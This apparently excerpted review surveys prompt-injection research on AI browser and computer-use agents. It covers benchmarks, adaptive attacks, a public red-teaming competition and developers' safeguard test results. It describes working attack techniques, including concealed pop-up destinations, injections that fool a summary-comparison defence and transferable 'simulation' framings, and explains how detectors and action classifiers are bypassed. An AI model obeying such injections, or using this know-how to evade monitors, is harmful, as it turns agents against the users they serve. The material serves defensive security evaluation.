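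Three benchmarks from 2025 gave the attacker a larger goal. In WASP, Evtimov and colleagues placed hand-written instructions in material that any user of a site could post, such as Reddit comments. They scored separately whether the agent began to follow the instructions and whether the attack reached its goal. Saban reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet began to follow the instructions in 58.3% of cases, while attackers reached their goal in 0% to 17%, depending on the model. RedTeamCUA, by Liao and colleagues, combined websites with an operating system and planted instructions in editable web content. Its reported attack success rates were 42.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 60% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. In VPI-Bench, Cao and colleagues used pop-ups, emails and chat messages that openly stated the malicious task. Language models judged whether the agent had attempted the task and whether it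 had finished.

A later re-run of VPI-Bench's pop-ups helps to explain the gap between the two scores. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested them on an undefended browser agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that anyone can download. The agent tried to follow the injection in 98.8% of 171 runs but completed the attacker's task in only 35.1%. When the task was just to upload a file, it succeeded in 59 of 63 runs. When it also had to delete or edit a file in Google Drive, it succeeded in 1 of 108, although it submitted the attacker's form in nearly all of them. The agent seems to have failed because it lacked the skill to finish, not because it refused, so a more capable agent might have completed more of these attacks.

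### Old techniques against newer models

Saban tested whether the techniques behind such high rates still worked on models from early 2026. The original researchers had mostly not released their exact attack text, so he wrote his own versions from the descriptions in their papers. He built eight websites, including a bank, a shop and a staff portal, and gave agents tasks that took between 4 and 12 actions. Each of his 56 attack templates contained an instruction to do something distinctive, such as visit a particular dummy address, so that software could detect whether the agent had complied.

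Of the benchmark's 793 runs, 564 were single-step tests of two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. About 6.5% of those attacks succeeded, and the successful ones all persuaded the agent to stop, typically with a notice that its task was already complete. None of 140 multi-step attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which puts a 95% upper limit of 2.6% on the success rate. This count excludes 18 runs without a valid target, including two apparent successes on a banking task whose correct answer changed during the experiment. The upper limit applies only to attacks of the kind Saban wrote, and it assumes that the attempts were independent, although they reused a small set of tasks and templates.

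Sonnet 4.6 didn't obey the injections even when it was instructed to follow any notices on the page. Saban concludes that the resistance comes from the model's training and not from the developer's instructions, though he tested four sets of instructions in only 24 runs total. Resistance was weaker in a separate test with material from VPI-Bench. The two newer models attempted the attacker's task in 1 of 30 runs with pop-ups, but in 5 of 20 runs where the malicious text was part of the page's content. Most of those five runs ended at a login screen.

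Saban attributes the high rates in earlier papers to attack text that a program had optimised by reinforcement learning. That may be true of some papers, but it can't explain the rates in WASP, which used handwritten injections. Saban also ran a simple automated attacker for 100 runs, with up to five tries at each case, and it never succeeded. This result doesn't support his explanation, though five tries are too few to rule it out. Better training of the models is at least as plausible a reason for the change. Saban cites Anthropic's figures for its internal browser attacks, which fell from 49.36% for Sonnet 4.5 to 1.29% for Sonnet 4.6.

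He also audited six earlier papers and found that an outsider could not fully reproduce the results of any of them. By his count, four of the six had tested a model that was no longer available, using attack text that the researchers hadn't released. He had planned to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Anthropic withdrew it before he could. Rates such as WASP's 58.3% are therefore best read as historical, since nobody can now check them and they describe models that people no longer use.

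The same two models did much worse in a test of coding agents, in which the attacker wrote a malicious "skill file", a document of instructions that a coding agent loads at the start of a session. The best hand-written attack succeeded in all 40 runs against Sonnet 4.6 and in 79 of 100 against GPT-5.4. Averaged over all of Saban's methods, the success rates were 33.3% and 66.8%, respectively. He argues that developers have hardened their models mainly for the browser, where most public testing takes place. However, the two tests differ in more than the location of the attack, because an agent loads a skill file to follow it but has no reason to take orders from a web page. The results still show that a low attack success rate on web pages is weak evidence of how the same model will handle other untrusted files.

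### Who bears the harm

StakeBench, the shopping benchmark by Wang and colleagues, produced the success rates of about 42% to 69% given earlier, far above Saban's. It used somewhat older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in two publicly available agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse. Many of its attacks also had goals close to the user's, which made a large difference. When the attacker promoted a product from the category the user was shopping for, the attack succeeded in 70.83% of runs with BrowserUse and 79.17% with NanoBrowser. Promoting a product from another category reduced the rates to 30.56% and 27.78%. When the goal was unrelated to any purchase, the rate fell to 5.56% with BrowserUse but stayed at 27.78% with NanoBrowser.

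Wang and colleagues sorted the attacks by victim. Attacks on users, such as attempts to obtain personal details or induce a purchase, succeeded in about 50% of runs and disrupted the user's task in about 19%. Attacks on sellers, such as biased reviews or malicious cancellations, succeeded in about 58% and disrupted the task in about 37%. Many of the attacks on users were therefore stealthy, leaving the user's task intact. The researchers also labeled every attack on a user or seller as harming the shop's platform, for example by faking a notice from it, which is partly why harm to the platform looks almost universal.

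Attack success rates depended on the whole agent, not just its model. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the rate by 26.92 percentage points in NanoBrowser, but by less than one point in BrowserUse. An agent's ordinary failures can also make it look safer than it is. In one set of tests, attacks on BrowserUse succeeded in 70.8% of runs when the agent started from the shop's homepage, and in 97.2% when the researchers placed it directly in front of the injection. In some of the runs from the homepage, the agent apparently got lost before reaching the injection. Better navigation could therefore raise the attack success rate even if the model became no easier to deceive.

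Inconsistencies on the page made the attack less effective against some models. When a hostile review carried a rating that contradicted it, the attack's success rate fell from 55.56% to 19.44% with GPT-5 but stayed at 86.11% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. This effect offers little protection, because whoever writes the review also chooses the rating. Attacks through images also worked. In a small trial with three packs of Diet Pepsi, the researchers added false promotional claims to the photograph of the least popular pack, and the share of runs in which the agent chose it rose from 10% to 76.67%. A low customer rating reduced that share to 23.33%.

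StakeBench tested no defences. A language model judged the results, and about 91% of its decisions on whether an attack had succeeded matched those of human reviewers.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Every attack described so far, apart from those in Saban's small automated trial, was fixed. A defence that stops fixed attacks may only have learned to recognise their wording. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaking, using a method chosen to suit each one. Most of these defences had originally been reported to keep attack success rates near zero.

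Every attack repeated the same cycle of proposing text, running it against the defended model, scoring the result and using the score to write a better version. In one form, a language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts. Another used reinforcement learning to train a model to write attacks, in repeated sessions of five tries each. A third used the defended model's internal calculations to decide which words to change. The researchers also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

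Three of the defences changed only the prompt, and one of these targeted jailbreaking. The other two were spotlighting, described in the previous section, and a method that repeated the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model following it. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful attack presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before doing what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this attack, because the agent treats the attacker's task as part of that request.

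Adversarial training did no better. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained this way, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks 96% of the time. Another trained model, StruQ, failed in every case the researchers tried. Many of the successful attacks imitated instructions from the system's developer. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier work on image recognition, where training on a prepared set of attacks gave little protection and only training that generated new attacks as it went along produced real robustness. OpenAI's automated attacker, which keeps supplying new attacks for training, is closer to the second approach.

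Four other defences were detectors that screened text for injections. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them, including Google's commercial product Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Some of the successful injections read like a routine office policy, so a detector could catch them only by also flagging a good deal of harmless writing.

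MELON, another of the 12 defences, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent takes the same actions in both runs, MELON attributes them to the untrusted text. An automated attacker without information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time. When the researchers gave it a description of the defence, it wrote injections that told the agent to ignore them if it was producing a summary, and its success rate rose to 95%.

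People were even better attackers than the software. In a subset of cases that both attempted, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them. An automated test that finds no weakness is therefore not good evidence that a defence is secure.

These attackers had considerable advantages. The automated search had access to a detector's confidence level, which a real attacker usually wouldn't. The researchers also set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten at all. They still recommend detectors for stopping unsophisticated attackers. None of the tests involved an agent that looks at a screen, so they don't directly show whether pop-ups and page layouts offer attackers the same opportunities.

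### A public competition

Some of that evidence comes from a much larger competition, which the security company Gray Swan ran in late 2025 with support from AI developers and the British government's AI Security Institute. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. Eight of the 41 scenarios involved computer use. In those, the agent used web pages such as booking systems and moderation dashboards, and the participant controlled an element such as a sidebar or advert.

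To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply to the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. They could look at the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. The success rate among submitted attacks was 12.8%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model. Attacks on it succeeded in 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts, or roughly 1,670 times. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant, with attacks succeeding in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 60 times. The success rate was 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% against Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Participants found at least one working attack on Gemini in every scenario that counted towards the results, and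 on Opus in 13 of 37. Gemini and Opus were both more vulnerable in the computer-use scenarios, where attacks succeeded 16.2% of the time against Gemini and 1.1% against Opus, compared with 0.6% when Opus used clearly defined tools.

For each model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Participants kept finding attacks that worked on even the most resistant models, so a low success rate delayed successful attacks but did not prevent them.

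Dziemian and colleagues then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 in this sample that had worked on Opus succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others, so an attacker who can break a strong model can often break weaker ones with the same attack. Attacks that had worked on the most vulnerable models rarely worked on the resistant ones, and none of those that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. One style of attack, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation with its own control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on 9 models with only small changes of wording.

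The competition favoured attackers in some respects. They could read the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, and the organisers had asked developers to switch off any filters that would normally screen the text. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That holds for an average participant but not for the best ones, because the rates include every failed experiment by people of very different abilities, and a few skilled participants produced a disproportionate share of the successes. A real attacker would also reuse an attack that had worked rather than pick one at random from all the attempts. Most of the models ran without the extended reasoning that people often turn on, and all date from 2025. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition, with rounds up to August 2026 according to the *Beam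 Model Technical Report* (2026).

### AdaptiveVPI: pop-ups with concealed destinations

Zhang and colleagues extended adaptive testing to agents that look at web pages. Their benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, tests visual prompt injection, in which the agent reads the attacker's instructions from the image of the page. VPI-Bench's pop-ups had stated the malicious task openly, whereas AdaptiveVPI's look like ordinary website notices. The harm comes from where the button leads, and that address is in the page's code but does not appear in the screenshot.

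The researchers used pictures of ten real websites, among them Amazon, Booking, the BBC and Airbnb, and gave the agent one harmless task for each, such as finding the cheapest 55-inch television at Walmart. They laid one of six pop-ups over each picture. Two asked visitors to prove they were human, two asked them to sign in, and two asked for permission to send notifications or add a browser extension. The pop-up's button led to one of three traps: a file that downloaded at once, a page that asked for a username and password, or a page that asked the visitor to grant access. Combining the websites, pop-ups and traps gave 180 pages. The researchers built one set of 180 for browser agents, which received a list of the page's clickable elements as well as the screenshot, and another for agents that received only screenshots, for 360 in total. Every site was a local copy, and the passwords and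 files were harmless.

They measured three levels of hijacking:

- Diversion means that the agent reached the attacker's page.
- Engagement means that it clicked, typed or otherwise interacted there.
- Compromise means that it requested the file, typed something into the login page, or granted access.

If a defence raised an alarm at step $\alpha$, the run ended. Diversion counted if the agent reached the attacker's page at or before step $\alpha$, because a detector has to process a page before it can flag it. Engagement and compromise counted only if they happened before step $\alpha$. The download trap has no page to visit, so only the compromise score includes it.

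#### The attacker

The fixed attack used the researchers' original pages. In the adaptive attack, a language model rewrote the page to get past a particular defence. The model received a plain description of how the defence worked, but not its code or internal values. After each try it received feedback, such as the detector's explanation for an alarm. It could change the wording of the pop-up and its button within strict length limits, and choose between a few backgrounds. It could not change the user's task, the trap or the address behind the button. It had ten rounds, including the original page, and stopped once one version worked. The researchers then ran the chosen version three more times and counted only those runs.

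#### The defences

Six of the 11 defences were detectors, which inspect the page and stop the run if they find an attack. WARD, a model that comes in two sizes, reads the user's task, the screenshot and the page's code, and classifies the page as malicious or harmless. SnapGuard measures how much visual detail the screenshot contains and searches its text for phrases that give instructions. The other three detectors came from an earlier benchmark. Two compare a numerical summary of the page with examples of known attacks, one using the page's image and the other its text. The third prompts a vision model to judge whether the page contains an injection.

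DeAction is a classifier that checks each action before the agent takes it, using the screen, the user's task and a summary of the agent's earlier actions, and blocks any action that doesn't serve the task. The other four defences changed only the agent's prompt. Three added warnings from the pop-up study, VPI-Bench and WASP, which told the agent to disregard injections, ignore pop-ups or reject instructions that conflicted with the user's goal. The fourth, In-Context Defense, added a few worked examples of an agent spotting an attack and declining to follow it.

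#### The results

The table shows how often the agent was compromised, over 540 runs for each figure. The agent in all of them was Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Defence | Browser agent, fixed | Browser agent, adaptive | Screenshot agent, fixed | Screenshot agent, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | not tested | 92.0% | not tested |
| WARD, small | 88.7% | 95.4% | 92.0% | 96.3% |
| WARD, large | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
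| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| Image comparison | 89.3% | 95.6% | 92.0% | 96.9% |
| Text comparison | 89.3% | 94.3% | not applicable | not applicable |
| Vision model as detector | 89.3% | 95.9% | 92.0% | 95.9% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| VPI-Bench warning | 89.4% | 96.7% | 96.5% | 99.1% |
| Pop-up study warning | 91.9% | 94.8% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| WASP warning | 93.7% | 97.4% | 97.2% | 98.7% |
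| In-Context Defense | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| Average with a defence | 81.4% | 91.99% | 78.2% | 91.87% |

Most of these defences had already failed against the fixed pages, so the adaptive averages of about 92% don't measure the effect of adaptation alone. The three detectors from the earlier benchmark never raised an alarm on the fixed pages. Adaptation made a large difference only to the few defences that had been working. SnapGuard accounts for more than half of the increase in the browser agent's average, and SnapGuard, DeAction and In-Context Defense account for most of the increase in the screenshot agent's.

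For some defences, whether an attack concealed its destination seems to have mattered more than whether it adapted. On VPI-Bench's pop-ups, which stated their purpose, both versions of WARD reduced the browser agent's compromise rate to zero, as did SnapGuard and DeAction. On AdaptiveVPI's fixed pages, which concealed the destination, the two versions of WARD let through 88.7% and 87.0% of attacks. For browser agents, WARD could read the page code as well as the screenshot, so the address was available to it, but it appears to have relied on suspicious wording.

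SnapGuard's success with the fixed pages was partly accidental. Nearly all its alarms came from the check on visual detail, because the test pages had plain borders and the attacker's landing pages were almost empty. In one case the attacker learned from the feedback that its page was too plain, put a picture of the real website behind the form, and got past SnapGuard. DeAction's alarms were better founded. It blocked clicks on the notification and extension pop-ups because they had nothing to do with the user's shopping, and the attacker responded by presenting the permission as necessary for seeing prices.

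The three levels also show where each attack stopped. In runs with an attacker's page, the browser agent with no defence always reached the page, but did nothing there in 15.3% of them. If researchers counted only completed attacks, they might credit a defence with stopping attacks that would have failed without it.

#### False alarms

DeAction's protection came with false alarms. On harmless pages, half of which had an ordinary cookie banner, it raised an alarm in 43 of 60 runs with the browser agent and 5 of 60 with the screenshot agent. Few people would tolerate a browser agent that stopped on most pages. The other detectors raised no false alarms on these pages, but most had caught few attacks or none.

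Zhang and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained the larger version of WARD on their own attack pages. The retrained detector stopped every attack in their test, but it also flagged 76.7% of harmless pop-ups for the browser agent and 38.9% for the screenshot agent, up from 1.1% for both. It had apparently learned to treat pop-ups in general as attacks. The researchers report its result only against the fixed pages, so it may have been no better than the others against an attacker who adapted to it.

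#### What Zhang and colleagues didn't test

Many of the pages the attacker had prepared against Qwen3-VL-8B also worked on other models. Zhang and colleagues took the pages that had compromised Qwen in at least two of three runs and tried them on Google's Gemma 4 and Meta's Muse Glimmer, with the same defences in place. Gemma 4's average compromise rate was 84.1% as a browser agent and 92.2% as a screenshot agent. Muse Glimmer's rates were 94.7% and 83.9%. An attacker could therefore develop pages on a free model and use them against someone else's agent, at least if the two were of similar strength. The competition's results suggest that this works much less well against the most resistant models.

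All three models are open-weight, so anyone can download them, and they are much smaller than the models behind the leading commercial agents. Zhang and colleagues didn't test Claude for Chrome, ChatGPT Atlas or Chrome with Gemini, or the safeguards that go with those products, such as Anthropic's probes and action classifiers, Chrome's lists of permitted websites, or OpenAI's check on whether an address is already public. A list of permitted websites might stop the agent from following a button to an unknown site even if the pop-up looked innocent, but AdaptiveVPI provides no evidence either way. DeAction also ran with a different model from the one its designers had used.

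Some features of the design may have raised the rates. The website behind each pop-up was only a picture, so the agent probably couldn't continue its task on the page, and the pop-up's button may have been the most promising thing to click. The login trap counted as a success if the agent typed anything, even if it wasn't a real password. In other ways the attack was weak, since the attacker had only ten rounds and used the same small model as the agent. Zhang and colleagues say that their rates are not an upper limit.

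Adaptive tests can show whether a defence survives a determined attacker who knows how it works. A defence that fails after ten rounds of rewriting by a small model is unlikely to hold against a skilled criminal. The percentages don't measure how often users are harmed, because the researchers put an attack in front of the agent in every run. If a share $q$ of the pages that agents visit contain an attack, and each attack succeeds with probability $p$, then attackers succeed on a share $q \times p$ of visits. These experiments estimate $p$ for a particular attacker, model and defence, but estimating $q$ requires observing the live web. If $p$ were 92% and one page in a million contained an attack, attackers would succeed about once in every 1.1 million visits. They would succeed more than five times as often if $p$ were only 0.5% but one page in a thousand contained an attack.

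## Developers' own tests of trained resistance, content screening and action checks

AdaptiveVPI left out the leading commercial agents and the safeguards that surround them. The companies that sell those agents test both, and some publish results. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that no attack in its browser test had succeeded against Claude Opus 5 with every safeguard switched on. In November 2025, it had reported an attack success rate of about 1% for an older model, Opus 4.5, but a harder test later gave nearly 17% for the same model with the best safeguards of that time. What a 0% rate means therefore depends on how the safeguards work and which attacks the company used.

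### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, a developer attacks its own model and trains it on those attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and receives a reward for good results.

In November 2025, Anthropic described how it trains Claude to resist prompt injections. It shows Claude simulated web content containing injections and rewards the model for identifying the malicious instructions and refusing to follow them, even when the text sounds official or urgent. These rewards make Claude more likely to do both.

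The method needs a steady supply of attacks, so Anthropic keeps a library of them from its automated attackers, outside red-teamers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack succeeds against a current model, the company adds it to the library and uses it to train later models and detectors. Claude should therefore do best against attacks that resemble those in the library, and a test built from similar attacks will overstate its resistance to other kinds.

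OpenAI also trains the attacker. OpenAI described the process in its December 2025 article on the Atlas browser:

1. The attacker, itself a language model, looks for an injection that will make the browser agent do something harmful, such as send an email or make a bank transaction.
2. While it is still reasoning, it tries out drafts in the simulator described earlier and revises them before it commits to a final attack.
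3. Reinforcement learning strengthens the strategies that succeed, so the attacker improves from one attack to the next.
4. OpenAI trains the browser agent against the best attacks, giving priority to those that currently beat it.

The simulator helps because harmful tasks are long. An agent may take dozens of steps before it sends the email, and a single pass or fail at the end gives the attacker little information about what went wrong. The attacker can use a full record of the agent's reasoning to find where the agent flagged something as suspicious. OpenAI considers this access an advantage over real attackers.

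OpenAI says that most earlier automated tools could only make a model output a particular phrase or take one unwanted step. Its own automated attacker steered agents through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps, and found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI then gave all Atlas users a newly trained agent. It didn't publish attack success rates from before or after the training, so outsiders can't tell how much the training helped.

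A later attacker, GPT-Red, works in much the same way. The Hacker News (2026) describes it as a model that sends a prompt and uses the target's response to revise its approach, repeating this until it reaches a goal such as uploading sensitive data. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI also tested it on GPT-5.1 and found that it produced a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The scenarios came from an internal copy of the arena that Dziemian and colleagues used for their competition.

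Nasr and colleagues had found the opposite, with human competitors doing better than their software. Anthropic also said in November 2025 that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks. The two percentages don't show how much effort each side put in, so they are weak evidence that software has overtaken people in general. According to gmagazine's *OpenAI Details GPT-Red*, OpenAI concedes that it still needs people to test image attacks and attacks that unfold over several turns. Image attacks are especially relevant to an agent that works from screenshots, as AdaptiveVPI's fake website notices showed.

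A newer model can also be less resistant than the one before it. In the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the safety report published with the model), Anthropic reported that 7.14% of attempts succeeded in a computer-use test, about 15 times the 0.46% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic said that the new model mistook harmless content for an injection less often. thezvi, an outsider, suggests in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the company probably removed some of the training against injections because it encouraged dishonesty, but this is a guess. Developers do have to balance resistance against other qualities, and the balance can shift between releases.

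### Probes on tool results

In addition to training the model itself, Anthropic uses probes to screen the content Claude reads. Claude opens a page or an email through a tool call, which returns the content as a tool result. As Claude processes the result, it produces a large set of numbers that represent what it has read, and Anthropic trains the probes on these internal representations. If a probe flags the content, Claude receives a warning to treat it with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user before acting.

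The warning doesn't remove the attacker's text, so the defence still relies on the model to heed the warning. But a false alarm does less damage, because Claude can look at the page again and carry on, whereas the detectors in AdaptiveVPI ended the run whenever they raised an alarm.

Probes reduced attack success more in coding tasks than in computer-use tasks. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. With probes, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 7.03% to 2.09% in coding tasks, but only from 7.14% to 5.11% in computer-use tasks. Given 200 tries at each of 14 computer-use scenarios, the attacker succeeded at least once in 7 scenarios without probes and 8 with probes. The extra success came from one lucky attempt, so probes probably didn't make the agent more vulnerable,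 but they didn't stop a persistent attacker.

Anthropic says it tries to limit delays and interference with ordinary use. It doesn't publish a false-positive rate for the probes alongside these results, so readers can't tell how often the probes raise false alarms.

### Action classifiers

Claude in Chrome's action classifier checks whether steps such as opening a new website or typing into a page fit the user's request. Anthropic calls the probes and classifier together "auto mode". It lets Claude act without asking the user to approve every step, so the classifier replaces some of the user's own checking.

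Unlike Google's version, Anthropic's classifier has access to the latest screenshot, according to the Anthropic help page on using the extension safely. The screenshot can show, for example, that a button marked "Continue" is on a payment page. But it may also contain the injection, so an attacker could try to deceive the classifier along with the agent.

Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat the probes and the classifier independently, because one layer acts on incoming content and the other on outgoing actions. Suppose that an injection persuades the undefended model with probability $p$, that a share $m$ of those attacks still work despite the probe, and that the classifier lets through a share $c$ of the resulting actions. If the layers fail independently, the overall success rate is

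$p \times m \times c$.

With $p$ at 30%, $m$ at 50% and $c$ at 2%, that is 0.3%. Two mediocre defences can therefore make a good one.

The assumption that the two layers fail independently is weak, since some attacks may be hard for both to catch. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice, an attacker could send a convincing invoice with the wrong account number. The text would contain no obvious command for the probe to find, and the payment would match the user's request. Wang and colleagues found that attacks on shopping agents succeeded most often when the attacker's goal was close to the user's, which is when comparing an action with the user's request helps least.

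### The 2025 browser tests

Anthropic first published figures for a browser agent in August 2025, when it offered an early version of its Chrome extension to 1,000 subscribers. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports on 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The agent ran in an autonomous mode, without asking for the usual approvals. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them.

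One successful attack was an email that appeared to come from the user's employer. It asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and said that no further confirmation was necessary. Claude deleted the user's emails, but with the new safeguards it identified the message as a phishing attempt and did not delete anything.

The safeguards at that stage were mostly better instructions to the model and a block on certain kinds of website, such as financial services. Anthropic had only begun to build and test its more advanced classifiers. It also tested a smaller "challenge" set of four kinds of attack that exist only in browsers, including form fields hidden in a page's code and instructions placed in a tab's title. The safeguards cut the success rate of these attacks from 35.7% to 0%. The 11.2% is the better summary of the pilot because the company was already working to stop the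 attacks in the smaller set.

In November 2025, Anthropic switched to an automated attacker that combined techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment. Against Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attempts succeeded without safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Anthropic rounded the last figure to 1% and said it was still a meaningful risk. Other models showed the same pattern, with rates of 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9% for Sonnet 4.5, for example. The new safeguards therefore lowered the success rate much more than the new model did.

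The 1.4% is a share of attempts, so it doesn't measure the chance that an attacker with 100 tries would eventually succeed. It also covers only the attacks Claude encountered. Anthropic didn't say whether the pilot's 11.2% left out attacks the agent never encountered.

### The harder test of 2026

By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's latest models rarely failed its automated browser test. The company hired professional red-teamers to find stronger attacks in more complicated web environments, and selected 129 environments that it kept out of training. A program in each environment checks whether the injection succeeded, and each model faces 10 attempts per environment.

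Press reports said that 31.5% of attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The May card gives the same figures, which are shares of attempts made with extended thinking on (the model reasons at length before acting). In that setting, at least one attempt succeeded in 62.8% of the 129 environments without safeguards and in 5 of them (3.9%) with safeguards. With extended thinking off, 17.8% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded with them.

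Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers the same number of environments and repeats the figures for Opus 4.8 without safeguards, so the attacks were apparently the same. Without safeguards, Opus 5 failed in 3.70% of attempts and in 11 of the 129 environments, but it never failed with auto mode. Opus 4.8 with auto mode failed in one of 1,290 attempts, or about 0.08%.

In August, Anthropic published more results when it released Claude in Chrome to all paying users. Without probes or classifiers, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 had matched Opus 5's 0% on the original browser test, which the company has now retired. On the harder test, 17.6% of the attacks that reached Opus 4.5 succeeded, compared with 3.8% for Opus 5. With probes and the classifier, the rate was 0% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Fable 5. Anthropic checked the successful attacks by hand and said they were all in low-severity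 scenarios.

| Published | Attacks | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases from 29 scenarios | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Automated attacker with 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| May 2026 | Red-teamers' attacks in 129 environments | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | Red-teamers' attacks in 129 environments | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
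| August 2026 | Red-teamers' attacks | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| August 2026 | Red-teamers' attacks | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% |

### Why the figures don't form a trend line

The two rows for Opus 4.5 show that the measured effect of safeguards depends on which attacks are used, so the last column doesn't establish that the risk fell from 11.2% to 1.4% and then to zero. Anthropic's best safeguards of November 2025 cut the success rate by more than four-fifths on the automated attacks of the time, but only from 17.6% to 16.7% on the red-teamers' attacks. Those safeguards had probably learned to recognise techniques that the newer attacks didn't use.

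Sonnet 4.6's results differ even more between tests. Saban cited Anthropic's attack success rate of 1.29% for that model on an earlier set of internal browser attacks. On the red-teamers' attacks, the May card reports that 50.7% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 23.6% with them. The attackers had found better methods to use against the same model.

Anthropic also ran the November tests with extended thinking off and the August 2026 tests with it on. That setting alone changed Opus 4.8's rate from 17.8% to 31.5% in the May results. The company replaced the model that graded the attacks because the old one was no longer available. The new grading counts fewer failed attacks as successful. The later tests ran in Claude Cowork rather than the original extension.

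The rates from August 2026 cover only attacks that reached the model, and fewer attacks reached Opus 4.5 than reached the other models. Its 17.6% rate therefore overstates how often an attack planted on a website would have succeeded.

Comparisons within one test are more informative. On the 129 environments, Opus 5 without safeguards failed about one-eighth as often as Opus 4.8, which is evidence of better training. The test still favours some models over others, because the red-teamers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and Anthropic then tried them on other models. For Opus 5, they were in effect a strong set of fixed attacks, which may miss weaknesses peculiar to newer models.

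A newer or more capable model isn't always more resistant to these attacks. Without safeguards, Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, failed in 29.7% of attempts, while the smaller Sonnet 5 failed in 0.93%. With auto mode, neither failed. Nearly all of Mythos 5's protection therefore comes from the safeguards around it, and a company that built its own browser agent on such a model without equivalent safeguards would lose that protection.

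The July result supports a more limited conclusion than The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the 1,290 attempts were independent, zero successes would put a 95% upper limit of about 0.23% on the true success rate. But the ten attempts in each environment have a lot in common, so it is safer to count the 129 environments, which gives an upper limit of about 2.3% on the share that an attacker could break in ten tries. Both limits apply only to attacks like those tested.

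### Agents that operate a whole computer

Auto mode is available in Anthropic's products that work through Chrome. For agents that control other software through the screen, the company publishes results with probes but without the action classifier. Shade attacked each model 200 times in each of 14 scenarios, for a total of 2,800 attacks per model. The table shows the results with extended thinking on.

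| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 1.46% | 4 of 14 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 0.46% | 3 of 14 |
| Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |

For Opus 5, a rate of 0.54% means that about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one scenario. If every attempt had carried the same independent chance of success, 200 attempts per scenario would have broken about two-thirds of the scenarios. Instead, the model resisted every attempt in 13 scenarios and failed repeatedly in the other. The average rate hides this pattern, which matters because an attacker needs to find only one weak point and can then return to it.

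VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time in a screen-based system without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The same model resisted every attack in a coding environment. One overall rate for a model can therefore mislead, since a developer could truthfully report either 0% or 78.6%.

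### OpenAI's and Google's figures

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%. These figures are harder to apply to a browser agent because the average doesn't separate web pages from other kinds of content. OpenAI also dropped two older injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them.

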